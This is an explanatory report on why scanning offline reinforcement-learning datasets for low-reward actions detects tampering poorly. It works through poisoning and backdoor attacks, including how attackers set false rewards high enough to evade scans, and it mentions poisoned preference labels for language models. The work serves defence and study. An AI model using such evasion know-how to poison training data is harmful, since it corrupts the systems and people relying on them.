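# Detecting tampered training data in offline reinforcement learning by scanning for low-reward actions

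## Offline datasets, rewards and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward over time. In online training, the usual form, the agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of actions and rewards that someone recorded earlier, without acting during training.

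Anyone who can edit an offline dataset can influence the policy trained on it. An obvious precaution is a low-reward scan, which searches the records for actions with low rewards and distrusts them. How well this works depends on what a recorded reward measures and what an attacker can change.

### Learning from a fixed file

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) classifies training by where the data come from. An online agent updates its policy on data that the policy has just collected. Off-policy methods also reuse older experience stored in a buffer, but each new version of the policy still adds new data to the buffer. An offline agent learns only from a fixed dataset that some behaviour policy collected beforehand. The people training it may not know what that behaviour policy was, and the policy they train acts in the real environment only after training.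 Because writers sometimes use "off-policy" and "batch" for any learning from stored data, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reserves "offline" for learning with no further data collection, as this report does.

Offline reinforcement learning is most appealing where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous, as with patients, robots or traffic. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents as possible behaviour policies, which generate the data. One dataset may mix several of these, so even an untampered dataset can contain both careful and clumsy behaviour.

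An online agent with a wrong estimate of an action's value can correct it by trying the action and receiving the real reward. An offline agent cannot, and its training method may even reinforce the error. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) explains that offline algorithms either keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the dataset or lower the estimated value of actions that the dataset does not cover. Both methods guard against overestimating untried actions, but when the data is corrupted, they pull the policy towards the corruption.

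### Five transitions

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a loading dock with a parcel. It can climb a ramp to the shelves, which gives a reward of −1 because it uses battery power, and then deliver the parcel for a reward of 10. Or it can take a level corridor, which gives a reward of 1 for saving power, and drop the parcel in a collection box for a reward of 2. Someone has recorded one run along each route.

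| Record | Trajectory | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | dock | climb | −1 | ramp |
| 2 | A | ramp | drive on | 0 | shelves |
| 3 | A | shelves | deliver | 10 | end |
| 4 | B | dock | go round | 1 | corridor |
| 5 | B | corridor | drop parcel | 2 | end |

Each row is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The rows of one run, in order, form a trajectory. Real datasets have the same layout but hold thousands or millions of transitions, with states made of sensor readings or images.

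The reward scores a single step. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, trajectory A has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, and trajectory B has 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The remaining quantities follow the definitions in Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The warehouse is deterministic and each action occurs once, so each action's value equals its recorded return, which gives Q(dock, climb) = 7.1 and Q(dock, go round) = 2.8. The returns from later steps give values of 9 for driving on from the ramp, 10 for delivering the parcel and 2 for dropping it. If outcomes are random, one can estimate Q by averaging the returns of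 many runs, but Murphy notes that these averages have a high variance because each return is a sum of many random rewards.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The behaviour policy left the dock once by each route, so V(dock) = (7.1 + 2.8) / 2 = 4.95. Subtracting this average gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state:

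A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Climbing has an advantage of 7.1 − 4.95 = 2.15, and going round has −2.15. Within any state, the weighted average of the advantages is zero. The robot always delivered the parcel when it was at the shelves, so delivering has an advantage of 0 despite its reward of 10.

A learner does not know the action values at the outset. It predicts them, and corrects its predictions with the temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares the prediction for one step with the reward plus the discounted prediction for the step after:

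δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. Suppose a half-trained learner predicts 5 for climbing and already correctly predicts 9 for driving on. The TD error of record 1 is then −1 + 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 2.1, so the learner raises its prediction for climbing until it reaches 7.1, where the error is zero. A large TD error can therefore come from a false record or from a learner that is still training.

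### Who can change what

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. According to *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the adversary for an offline dataset could be a data provider, a maintainer who makes datasets public, or anyone else able to alter and publish one. None of them needs access to the environment or to the training run.

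Contributors can invent anything in the trajectories they upload but cannot change other people's. A host who stores or republishes the dataset can edit every row. Labellers, who supply the rewards for behaviour that others recorded, can alter only those rewards. Labellers matter most where people rate a language model's answers, and Yang and colleagues warn that annotators may give wrong responses by accident or on purpose, or assign higher rewards to harmful answers. In some rating schemes, people only choose the better of two answers, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) deals with tampering in that kind of data. A dataset that contains only preferences has no reward column to scan for low values.

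Tampering can change any of the four parts of a transition, and the reward is the simplest case. Suppose record 4 shows a reward of 8 when the robot really earned 1. Going round now appears to be worth 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8, more than the 7.1 for climbing, so a learner will send the robot down the corridor. Compared with the predictions from the unaltered data, the altered record has a TD error of 9.8 − 2.8 = 7. But a learner trained on the altered data will come to predict 9.8, which reduces the error to zero. Some error would remain if the dataset also contained unaltered records of the same step, but it has none.

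The state, the action and the next state are equally open to change. Yang and colleagues tested offline algorithms by adding random noise, at a scale of one standard deviation, to 30% of the transitions, separately for states, actions, rewards and next states. In their format, the state and the next state of a row can be corrupted independently. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) uses whole trajectories, which have only three independent parts because the next state of one step is the state of the following step. The choice of format affects what a defender can detect. "Ramp" appears twice in trajectory A, as the next state of record 1 and as the state of record 2, so if only one of them is edited, a defender can find the mismatch with a simple comparison. That comparison is no longer possible once someone has shuffled the rows and dropped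 the trajectory labels.

### Single transitions and whole trajectories

When the tampering happens matters as much as which column it changes. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen et al., 2025) distinguishes transition-level tampering, which happens after collection and affects only the edited rows, from trajectory-level tampering, which happens during collection and can affect everything that follows.

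Suppose the robot in trajectory A is about to climb the ramp when an attacker interferes and sends it down the corridor. The later records accurately describe its trip down the corridor, so the file contains a second run like trajectory B, and no row contradicts another. Now suppose the attacker instead waits until the run is over and changes only the action in record 1 to "go round". Record 1 then shows going round leading to the ramp, while record 4 shows the same action leading to the corridor. Editing records after a run can leave contradictions that interference during collection need not leave, though such interference may change how often each kind of behaviour appears in the dataset.

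*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which trains policies with a guaranteed tolerance for tampering, counts one change for each trajectory that an attacker adds or removes and two for each one replaced, since replacing a trajectory means removing one and adding another. Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change. A tolerance of ten therefore covers five replaced trajectories under *COPA*'s count and ten under Liu and colleagues' count. Poisoning rates also depend on whether they are measured by transition or by trajectory. One false row in the warehouse file is 20% of the transitions but affects 50% of the trajectories. In a dataset of 100 runs with 1,000 steps each, one false row per run would give a poisoning rate of 0.1% by transition and 100% by trajectory.

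### General damage and backdoors

Attackers also have different goals. What NIST calls availability poisoning makes a model worse on all inputs, until it is unusable. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden response to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker puts into some training records and later shows to the finished model. For a self-driving car, the trigger might be a small roadside sign. The attacker must therefore influence both the training data and what the model observes in use. Targeted poisoning falls between these two, changing the model's behaviour in a few chosen situations without needing a trigger.

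Ordinary testing is more likely to expose an availability attack than a backdoor. NIST observes that availability attacks on classifiers usually come to light because standard performance figures drop sharply. A team that trained a robot on data poisoned this way would likewise see it fail in trials. A backdoored agent is meant to pass those trials. In *BAFFLE*, for instance, Gong and colleagues aim for agents that perform normally until the trigger appears. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that the data contain no backdoor, and the records themselves are one of the few places a defender can look before deployment.

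### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a scan

A scan gives every record a score and uses a threshold to decide which records to flag. A low-reward scan uses the recorded reward as the score and flags every record whose reward is below the threshold. In the warehouse file, a threshold of 0 flags record 1, and a threshold of 0.5 flags records 1 and 2.

Other scans score records by something other than reward. NIST describes an early method for spam filters that adds each sample to the training set and excludes it if the filter's accuracy falls. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, scan offline reinforcement learning data with a diffusion model, a network they train to estimate how much noise a sample contains. They score each step by the size of the noise estimate. The model also takes in the neighbouring steps, so a step can stand out because it does not fit the steps around it. All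 these methods assume that tampered records differ from honest ones by some measure. According to NIST, sanitising training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

To grade a scan, the tester needs a dataset in which the tampered records are known. Each record is then a true positive (TP, tampered and flagged), a false positive (FP, untampered but flagged), a false negative (FN, tampered but missed) or a true negative (TN, untampered and not flagged). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), a study of classifiers in biology, gives a small example that carries over directly. A detector examines 20 records, of which 10 are tampered in the first case and 5 in the second.

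| Measure | Formula | 10 of 20 tampered | 5 of 20 tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are tampered, and recall is the share of tampered records that the scan flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest records that the scan flags. F1 combines precision and recall in one number that is high only when both are high. The detector in the table has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, so it distinguishes tampered from honest records equally well in each. Its precision falls by almost half because there are more honest records to flag by mistake.

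Writing p for the poisoning rate makes the dependence explicit:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the same detector has a precision of 14%. At 1%, its precision is 1.5%, so it flags about 66 honest records for every tampered one. The baseline for any scan is to flag records at random. Such a scan flags the same proportion of tampered and honest records, so its recall equals its false positive rate and the formula reduces to a precision of p, the poisoning rate.

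For this reason, Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against relying on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Its baseline is the same whatever the share of positives, so the curve can look good even when most of the flags are wrong. They recommend plotting precision against recall instead, because the baseline of that curve changes with the share of positives. The baseline for F1 also changes with that share, though less obviously. Flagging every record in a dataset with a poisoning rate of 10% gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, so a detector that scores 0.15 there does worse by F1 than one that flags everything.

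## Why a low reward does not identify a tampered action

The *BAFFLE* paper considers scanning a dataset for low-reward actions as a tool for the attacker. Gong and colleagues need to know which action would be bad in a given state to plant their backdoor. They write that low-reward actions in the dataset are not necessarily bad, because people typically collect offline data by running a reasonable policy. Instead of the scan, which they consider the straightforward method, they use an agent trained to earn as little reward as possible.

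Their objection applies even more strongly to a defender. An attacker only has to infer from a low reward that an action was bad, but a defender must then also infer that the bad action came from tampering. This second inference can fail because honest policies also make mistakes. If either inference fails, the scan flags honest records and loses precision. The scan also misses any tampered records that do not have low rewards, which reduces its recall.

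### Immediate rewards and delayed consequences

The consequences of an action may arrive many steps after its reward. Suppose an agent can either wait, which pays 0 now and 10 at the next step, or grab, which pays 1 now and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values are:

Q(wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(grab) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

A low-reward scan with a threshold of 0.5 flags waiting, even though waiting is worth nine times as much as grabbing. The same problem occurs in the warehouse file, where a threshold of 0 flags only the climb up the ramp, the better of the two ways to leave the dock.

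Looking a few steps ahead does not always solve this. If the reward of 10 arrives k steps later, waiting is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ. That is still 1.09 when k is 21, so a defender might have to read 21 more records to learn that waiting was better.

An action's harm may not show up in the reward until several steps later. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator that rewards forward progress at each step and adds a final reward for completing or failing the task. In a hypothetical example with this kind of reward, a car swerves, keeps moving for two more steps and then crashes. Each step before the crash has a reward of 1, the crash has a reward of −10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The swerve then has a reward of 1 but a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 7.29 = −4.58. A scan for low rewards flags the step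 where the car crashes, when it is too late to avoid the crash, and misses the swerve that caused it.

### States that pay little whatever the agent does

In Mountain Car, a standard exercise described in Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to reach a goal at the top. The reward is −1 at every step until the car arrives. Good and bad actions therefore have the same reward, and a reward threshold flags either all of them or none. Bad driving lowers the total reward by adding steps, for example 1,000 instead of 100, but it doesn't lower the reward for any single step.

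Most tasks are less extreme, but rewards often depend more on where the agent is than on which action it chooses. The warehouse robot earns 0 on the ramp and 10 at the shelves, although it makes no mistake in either place. A scan that sorts records by reward will rank the ramp records near the bottom.

Deleting the flagged records can do damage. A threshold of 0.5 flags records 1 and 2, the climb and the drive along the ramp. If the defender deletes both, the dataset no longer contains any route from the dock to the shelves. A learner that stays close to the recorded behaviour will then take the corridor, which is what the attacker wanted when raising the reward of record 4 to 8.

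### Honest low rewards and the base rate

Some actions always have the lowest rewards in a dataset, however good the policy. A defender who flags the lowest 5% will flag 5% of even a near-perfect driver's actions, and these may include braking for a pedestrian or slowing down before a bend. With a weak policy, many of the low-reward actions really are bad, but nobody tampered with them.

Offline data often comes from weak policies. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) build their test datasets by mixing records from random, half-trained and expert policies, because they consider such mixtures more realistic than data from a single kind of policy. They also design a filter for low-quality records, which would be useless if low rewards were rare in honest data.

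How much these untampered transitions matter depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 transitions, 1% of them are tampered, and 80% of the tampered ones have rewards below the threshold. The scan then has a recall of 80%, which is a generous assumption. The table compares two such datasets that differ only in how many untampered transitions also have rewards below the threshold.

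| | 20% of honest transitions below threshold | 1% of honest transitions below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered transitions flagged | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Honest transitions flagged | 198,000 | 9,900 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 45% |

In the first dataset, the scan would flag about 25 honest records for every tampered one. In the second, more than half of the flags would still be wrong. A precision of 90% would require fewer than 900 false flags, or about 0.09% of the honest records.

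If recall really is 80%, deleting all the flagged records can still help despite low precision. In the first dataset, this would leave 2,000 tampered records among 794,000, reducing the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.25%. It would also remove a fifth of the honest data, including any useful actions that happened to receive low rewards.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches all 20 of those records and raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are still false. If it raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects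 that nobody will keep paying attention to them.

Poisoning rates of 1% or 10% are far higher than the 0.002% in Axelsson's example, so a scan of training data can tolerate more false alarms. But Axelsson also warns designers against any rule that harmless activity has even a remote chance of triggering, and in many tasks harmless activity triggers a low-reward rule constantly.

### When the attacker writes the rewards

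The discussion so far has assumed that the recorded rewards are true, but an attacker can also change them. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an attacker who adds a chosen amount to the recorded reward and leaves the state, action and next state unchanged. A scan for low rewards would then rely on values the attacker chose.

An attacker who wants the trained policy to take a bad action has a reason to give that action a high reward. Gong and colleagues point out that lowering the rewards of good actions makes the learner less likely to choose them, but does not necessarily make it choose the bad one. The tampered records in their datasets have a reward at the 75th percentile of the clean data, since many very high rewards could look suspicious.

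Of the 1,000,000 transitions in such a dataset, 100,000 are tampered and 900,000 are honest. If the tampered records replaced honest ones at random, about 675,000 of the remaining honest records have rewards below the 75th percentile. A scan that flags the lowest-reward fifth of the dataset therefore flags 200,000 honest records and no tampered ones. Deleting them leaves 100,000 tampered records among 800,000, which raises the poisoning rate from 10% to 12.5%.

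More generally, when every deleted record is honest, deleting a fraction d of the dataset changes the poisoning rate from p to:

p / (1 − d)

A stricter threshold raises the poisoning rate. If the defender deletes all 675,000 honest records with rewards below the tampered ones, the rate reaches about 31%, and the scan still removes no tampered records. Random deletion would leave the rate at 10%.

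A deleted record leaves no row to flag. Liu and colleagues count deletions, additions and alterations among the changes an attacker can make after the data is collected. If someone removes record 3, the delivery at the shelves, the remaining rewards don't look wrong, but the dataset no longer contains the reward that made the climb worthwhile.

### Thresholds for each state

A defender can compare each reward with others from the same state, instead of using one threshold for the whole dataset. This stops the scan from flagging the ramp merely because its reward is 0. It does not help when consequences are delayed. At the dock, the recorded rewards are −1 for climbing and 1 for going round, so climbing still has the lower reward. In Mountain Car, all rewards within a state are equal, so the comparison finds nothing.

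Records that share a state are also hard to find. An observation of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot often used in research, consists of 17 numbers for positions and speeds, and two records will rarely match in all of them. The defender therefore has to group similar states or train a model to predict the usual reward in each. Either way, the estimate comes partly from the suspect records.

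Backdoors add a further difficulty because the trigger is part of the observation. If the grouping separates observations with the trigger from those without it, the tampered records have no honest records in their groups to be compared with. If the grouping ignores the trigger, a tampered record with a high reward ranks near the top of its group, and the scan does not flag it.

### Scans by return

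Adding up the rewards of a whole run deals with delay more directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that rewards can be a misleading way to judge single transitions, because the result of training depends on sequences. They score each run by its average reward, or by an average of discounted rewards, and keep only the runs that score above the dataset's average. In their tests on simulated robots, offline algorithms learned better from these runs. The filter measures the quality of runs, and they did not design it to find tampering.

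The warehouse file shows how the two aims can conflict. Trajectory A has an average reward of (−1 + 0 + 10) / 3 = 3, and trajectory B has (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. The average of the two is 2.25, so the filter keeps A, the better run. If an attacker changes the reward in record 4 from 1 to 8, trajectory B's average rises to (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 and the dataset average rises to 4, so the filter keeps the tampered run and discards the unaltered one. Discounted returns give the same result, with 9.8 for B and 7.1 for A.

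Scoring whole runs also works poorly if the tampered records are spread at random through the file, because nearly every run then contains a similar share of them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 100 tampered records, and few runs contain fewer than 70 or more than 130. Flagging some runs and not others therefore gives a precision close to 10%, about what flagging at random would give.

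Luck also affects returns. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with one safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A filter that discards returns below 1 keeps only the winning attempts at this gamble, so the gamble appears as reliable as the safe action in the filtered data, although nobody has tampered with any record. When Paster and colleagues trained a model to imitate actions that had led to a high return, it averaged −0.02 in this game, compared with 1.0 for a method that estimates action values.

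*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes are random, selecting for high returns favours actions with a good best case, even if their average return is poor. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures of this method to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the policy should maximise, and finds that it makes cautious improvements to the policy when the two agree. Even then, a low return may come from an untampered run that went badly.

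High returns can also be wrong by accident. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that noisy real-world data may contain runs with high recorded returns and low recorded costs despite poor behaviour. The benchmark imitates this by rewriting the totals of some high-cost runs so that they look both safe and successful. A scan for low returns would not flag any of these runs.

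### Scans by advantage

Advantage is a better measure of a bad choice than reward or return, because it counts later rewards and compares an action with its alternatives. In the unaltered warehouse file, a scan for negative advantages flags going round, the worse choice at the dock. It does not flag driving on at the ramp, because that is the only recorded action there and has an advantage of 0.

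Honest mistakes also have negative advantages, so this scan still cannot separate a clumsy policy from an attacker. A more serious problem is that the defender has to estimate the advantages, usually from the dataset under suspicion. With the reward in record 4 changed to 8, the estimates become:

| | Value, unaltered file | Advantage, unaltered file | Value, tampered file | Advantage, tampered file |
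|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 7.1 | 2.15 | 7.1 | −1.35 |
| Go round | 2.8 | −2.15 | 9.8 | 1.35 |

The scan now flags the untampered climb but not the tampered record. The values are still correct for the warehouse that the data describe, where going round gives a reward of 8.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) formalizes the same idea. An adversary changes rewards and next states during data collection, so each corrupted trajectory has its own "corrupted value function" that is consistent with those changes. The goal is still to learn a policy that performs well in the uncorrupted environment, but a defender who has only the dataset cannot look up that environment's values.

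Some training methods use the estimated advantages directly, so the error affects the policy as well as the scan. Yang and colleagues study implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β × advantage), where β controls how strongly the method favours actions with higher advantages. With β = 1, climbing gets about 74 times the weight of going round under the unaltered warehouse values, but going round gets about 15 times the weight of climbing under the tampered values.

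Whether a defender can detect tampering by looking for unusual values instead of low ones depends on which part of the data the attacker changed. IQL learns its action values from targets, each the sum of a recorded reward and the discounted predicted value of the next state. Yang and colleagues took 2,048 samples of these targets after training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Extreme targets were much more common with corrupted next states than with clean data, but corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution. A search for extreme targets would therefore have done little to reveal the false rewards.

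### Prediction errors

TD errors seem to offer a way round false values, since they measure whether neighbouring predictions agree. A learner that has fitted the altered record 4 has no error there, however, and agreement between predictions does not make them correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over random outcomes. If Δ is the amount by which a predicted action value exceeds the true one, the size of the Bellman error is the size of:

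Δ(s, a) − γ × expected Δ(s′, a′)

When the two value predictions in the Bellman error are wrong in the same direction, their errors largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a learner that overestimates every action value by 100 has a Bellman error of only 1.

Missing records make the problem worse. Suppose the warehouse file contains record 4, in which the robot enters the corridor for a reward of 1, but not record 5. No record then limits the value the learner predicts for dropping the parcel. The learner could predict 20 for that action and 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 for going round, and the TD error of record 4 would be zero even though the true value of going round is 2.8. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when an action the policy may later take is missing from the dataset, infinitely many wrong value functions can fit the remaining records exactly.

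They found the same weakness even in a favourable setting, where they trained value functions on 1,000,000 transitions collected by the policy whose values they wanted to predict. The method that directly minimised the Bellman error had the lowest Bellman error, but its predicted values were not the most accurate. A defender who finds small Bellman errors throughout a dataset therefore learns little about whether the predicted values are accurate.

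A defender needs something from outside the suspect dataset to compare its records with. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025), for example, uses a small set of vetted records to decide how much weight to give each trajectory.

### Where a low-reward scan can work

A low-reward scan works best when the behaviour policy was close to expert, the attacker could not change the rewards, and the tampering made the agent do something that immediately lowers its reward. Expert data helps because untampered records rarely have low rewards. In the example with 1,000,000 transitions, precision rises to about 89% if only 0.1% of the untampered records fall below the threshold. This benefit does not extend to tasks such as Mountain Car, where even an expert cannot avoid low rewards.

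Suppose the dataset contains thousands of untampered deliveries at the warehouse shelves, each with a reward of 10. During one run, an attacker makes the robot drop the parcel on the floor, and a scoring system that the attacker cannot access records a reward of −5. That record stands out from the others at the shelves. It could still come from an accident, but there will be few enough such low-reward records for a person to check.

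The scan would miss an action that someone changed in the data after the run without updating the reward. For example, if someone changes the recorded action from "deliver" to "drop on floor", the row keeps the true reward of 10 for the delivery and stays above the threshold. A low-reward scan can catch crude action changes only if the recorded reward belongs to the changed action, either because the change happened during the run or because someone recalculated the reward afterward.

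The driving study by Chen, Feng and colleagues is a partial example of tampering that does lower returns. They assume a malicious annotator who can change actions and rewards, and their poisoned trajectories have lower total rewards than the originals. When they plotted each trajectory's cost and reward at a poisoning rate of 10%, the tampering slightly changed the low-cost, low-reward corner but hardly changed the overall spread. A defender with the clean dataset could notice that difference, but without it could mistake the same points for ordinary poor driving.

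A defender can estimate a threshold's false positive rate before relying on it by applying it to trusted records from the same policy and measuring the share it flags. Recall is harder to estimate, because trusted records contain no tampering and the defender does not know what rewards an attacker would have written.

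## Experiments with honest data from weak policies

Honest low rewards from weak policies are common in the datasets that researchers use to compare offline algorithms, so a low-reward scan would raise many false alarms. Researchers have also used these datasets to test how much false rewards harm a policy and whether discarding runs with low returns helps.

### The D4RL quality tiers

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published a collection of offline datasets that became a standard benchmark. For simulated robots such as Half-Cheetah, it offers several datasets of different quality. To compare tasks, they put returns on a common scale, where 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random and 100 is that of a trained expert:

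score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The average scores in the table come from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023).

| Tier | Source of the data | Average score, Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A policy with random initial settings and no training | −0.1 |
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early | 40.7 |
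| Medium-replay | Everything an agent recorded while training up to the medium level | 27.2 |
| Medium-expert | Equal amounts of medium and expert data | 64.4 |
| Expert | A near-optimal policy | 88.1 |

Each step of a Half-Cheetah run earns a reward for forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run with a low return also has a low average reward per step. The medium-expert dataset has 2,000,000 transitions, and its average of 64.4 is midway between 40.7 and 88.1. A filter that discarded the lower-scoring half would remove about a million transitions, all of them honest and most of them from the medium policy.

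Returns also vary within a tier. The medium-replay data covers an agent's training from its first failures until it is half-trained. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) measure how far the better trajectories exceed the dataset's average return. They square each trajectory's excess, count those below the average as zero, and take the mean. For Half-Cheetah, the result is about 50 times larger for medium-replay than for medium.

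Other papers describe similar mixtures outside this benchmark. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real-world datasets often combine optimal runs, exploratory noise and failed attempts. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) plots the returns of datasets for many robots. Expert runs cluster at high returns, replay data spreads widely, and datasets with 70% suboptimal data have many runs near the bottom of the return range.

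*Expert or not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) points out that the origin of real data is often unknown. But for well-known tasks, a defender can look up how much honest returns vary. *Minari* (2026), a public library of 338 datasets, including 31 from D4RL, publishes statistics on the returns in each dataset.

### Training with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested how much offline algorithms need correct rewards. They made three versions of each of 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of three robots, by replacing every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The states, actions and next states of the remaining records stayed the same. They then trained five algorithms on each version and scored the policies in the simulator by the true rewards, averaging over ten training runs.

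The table shows their results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, meaning it assumes the worst about actions the data does not cover. "Imitation" is a policy that copies the recorded actions without using the rewards.

| Dataset | Average of the data | Imitation | ATAC, true rewards | ATAC, all zero | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
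| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-Cheetah random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Half-Cheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-Cheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Half-Cheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-Cheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

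On the medium data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, ATAC scored higher with each kind of wrong reward than with the true rewards, and about twice as high as the data. With negated rewards, a scan for low rewards would have flagged the steps with the highest true rewards. With zero rewards, it would have flagged every step or none. On the medium-expert data for Half-Cheetah, however, wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by about half, to well below that of imitation.

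Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each dataset had 10 runs from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with added noise. A run ended when the arm succeeded, and otherwise continued for 500 steps. With random or negated rewards, no step had a reward below zero, so the long failed runs generally had much higher recorded returns than the successful ones. ATAC still inserted a peg in 83% of trials with random rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 82% with true rewards and 58% for imitation. In a drawer-opening task, its success rate fell from 72% with true rewards to 35% with zero rewards.

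These scores are somewhat optimistic because, for most algorithms, the researchers used the policies' true scores to choose up to two settings separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. Someone with only the dataset could not choose settings this way.

They also deleted the records of falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets when using wrong rewards, and this deletion sometimes mattered more than the rewards. On the medium data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the algorithm conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it scored only 2.1 with true rewards and no records of falls. The same deletion made little difference for ATAC on the medium Hopper data, where ATAC scored 88.1 with true rewards and no records of falls.

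### Pessimism and data coverage

Li and colleagues attribute their results to pessimistic algorithms combined with the way people collect data. Their example is a grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stops early when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner assigns the lowest value to whatever might follow the end of a short recording, so it learns behaviour that keeps it among recorded states for a long time. In this grid, that behaviour leads to the key. The learner found the same successful policy with all three kinds of wrong reward, while imitation failed.

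They call this preference a "survival instinct". They prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, whether or not the recorded rewards are correct:

maximise the return under the recorded rewards, while never taking an action in a state where the data has no record of it

The rewards matter only for choosing among the policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, training will produce a good one whatever the rewards are. With expert data, a policy can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. Hopper runs end when the robot falls, so staying within the data means staying upright, which is most of the task. Half-Cheetah runs never end early. A policy trained on the medium-expert data can stay within it by running like either the medium or the expert policy, and training needs correct rewards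 to select the better one.

Broader coverage can therefore lower performance when rewards are wrong. ATAC scored higher on Hopper's varied medium-replay data than on its medium data with true rewards (101.5 against 84.8), but lower with zero rewards (65.7 against 94.0).

The researchers also propose a measure of how little a dataset depends on its rewards. If J* is the best achievable return and J is the lowest return among policies trained on the three kinds of wrong reward, the measure is:

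J* / (J* − J)

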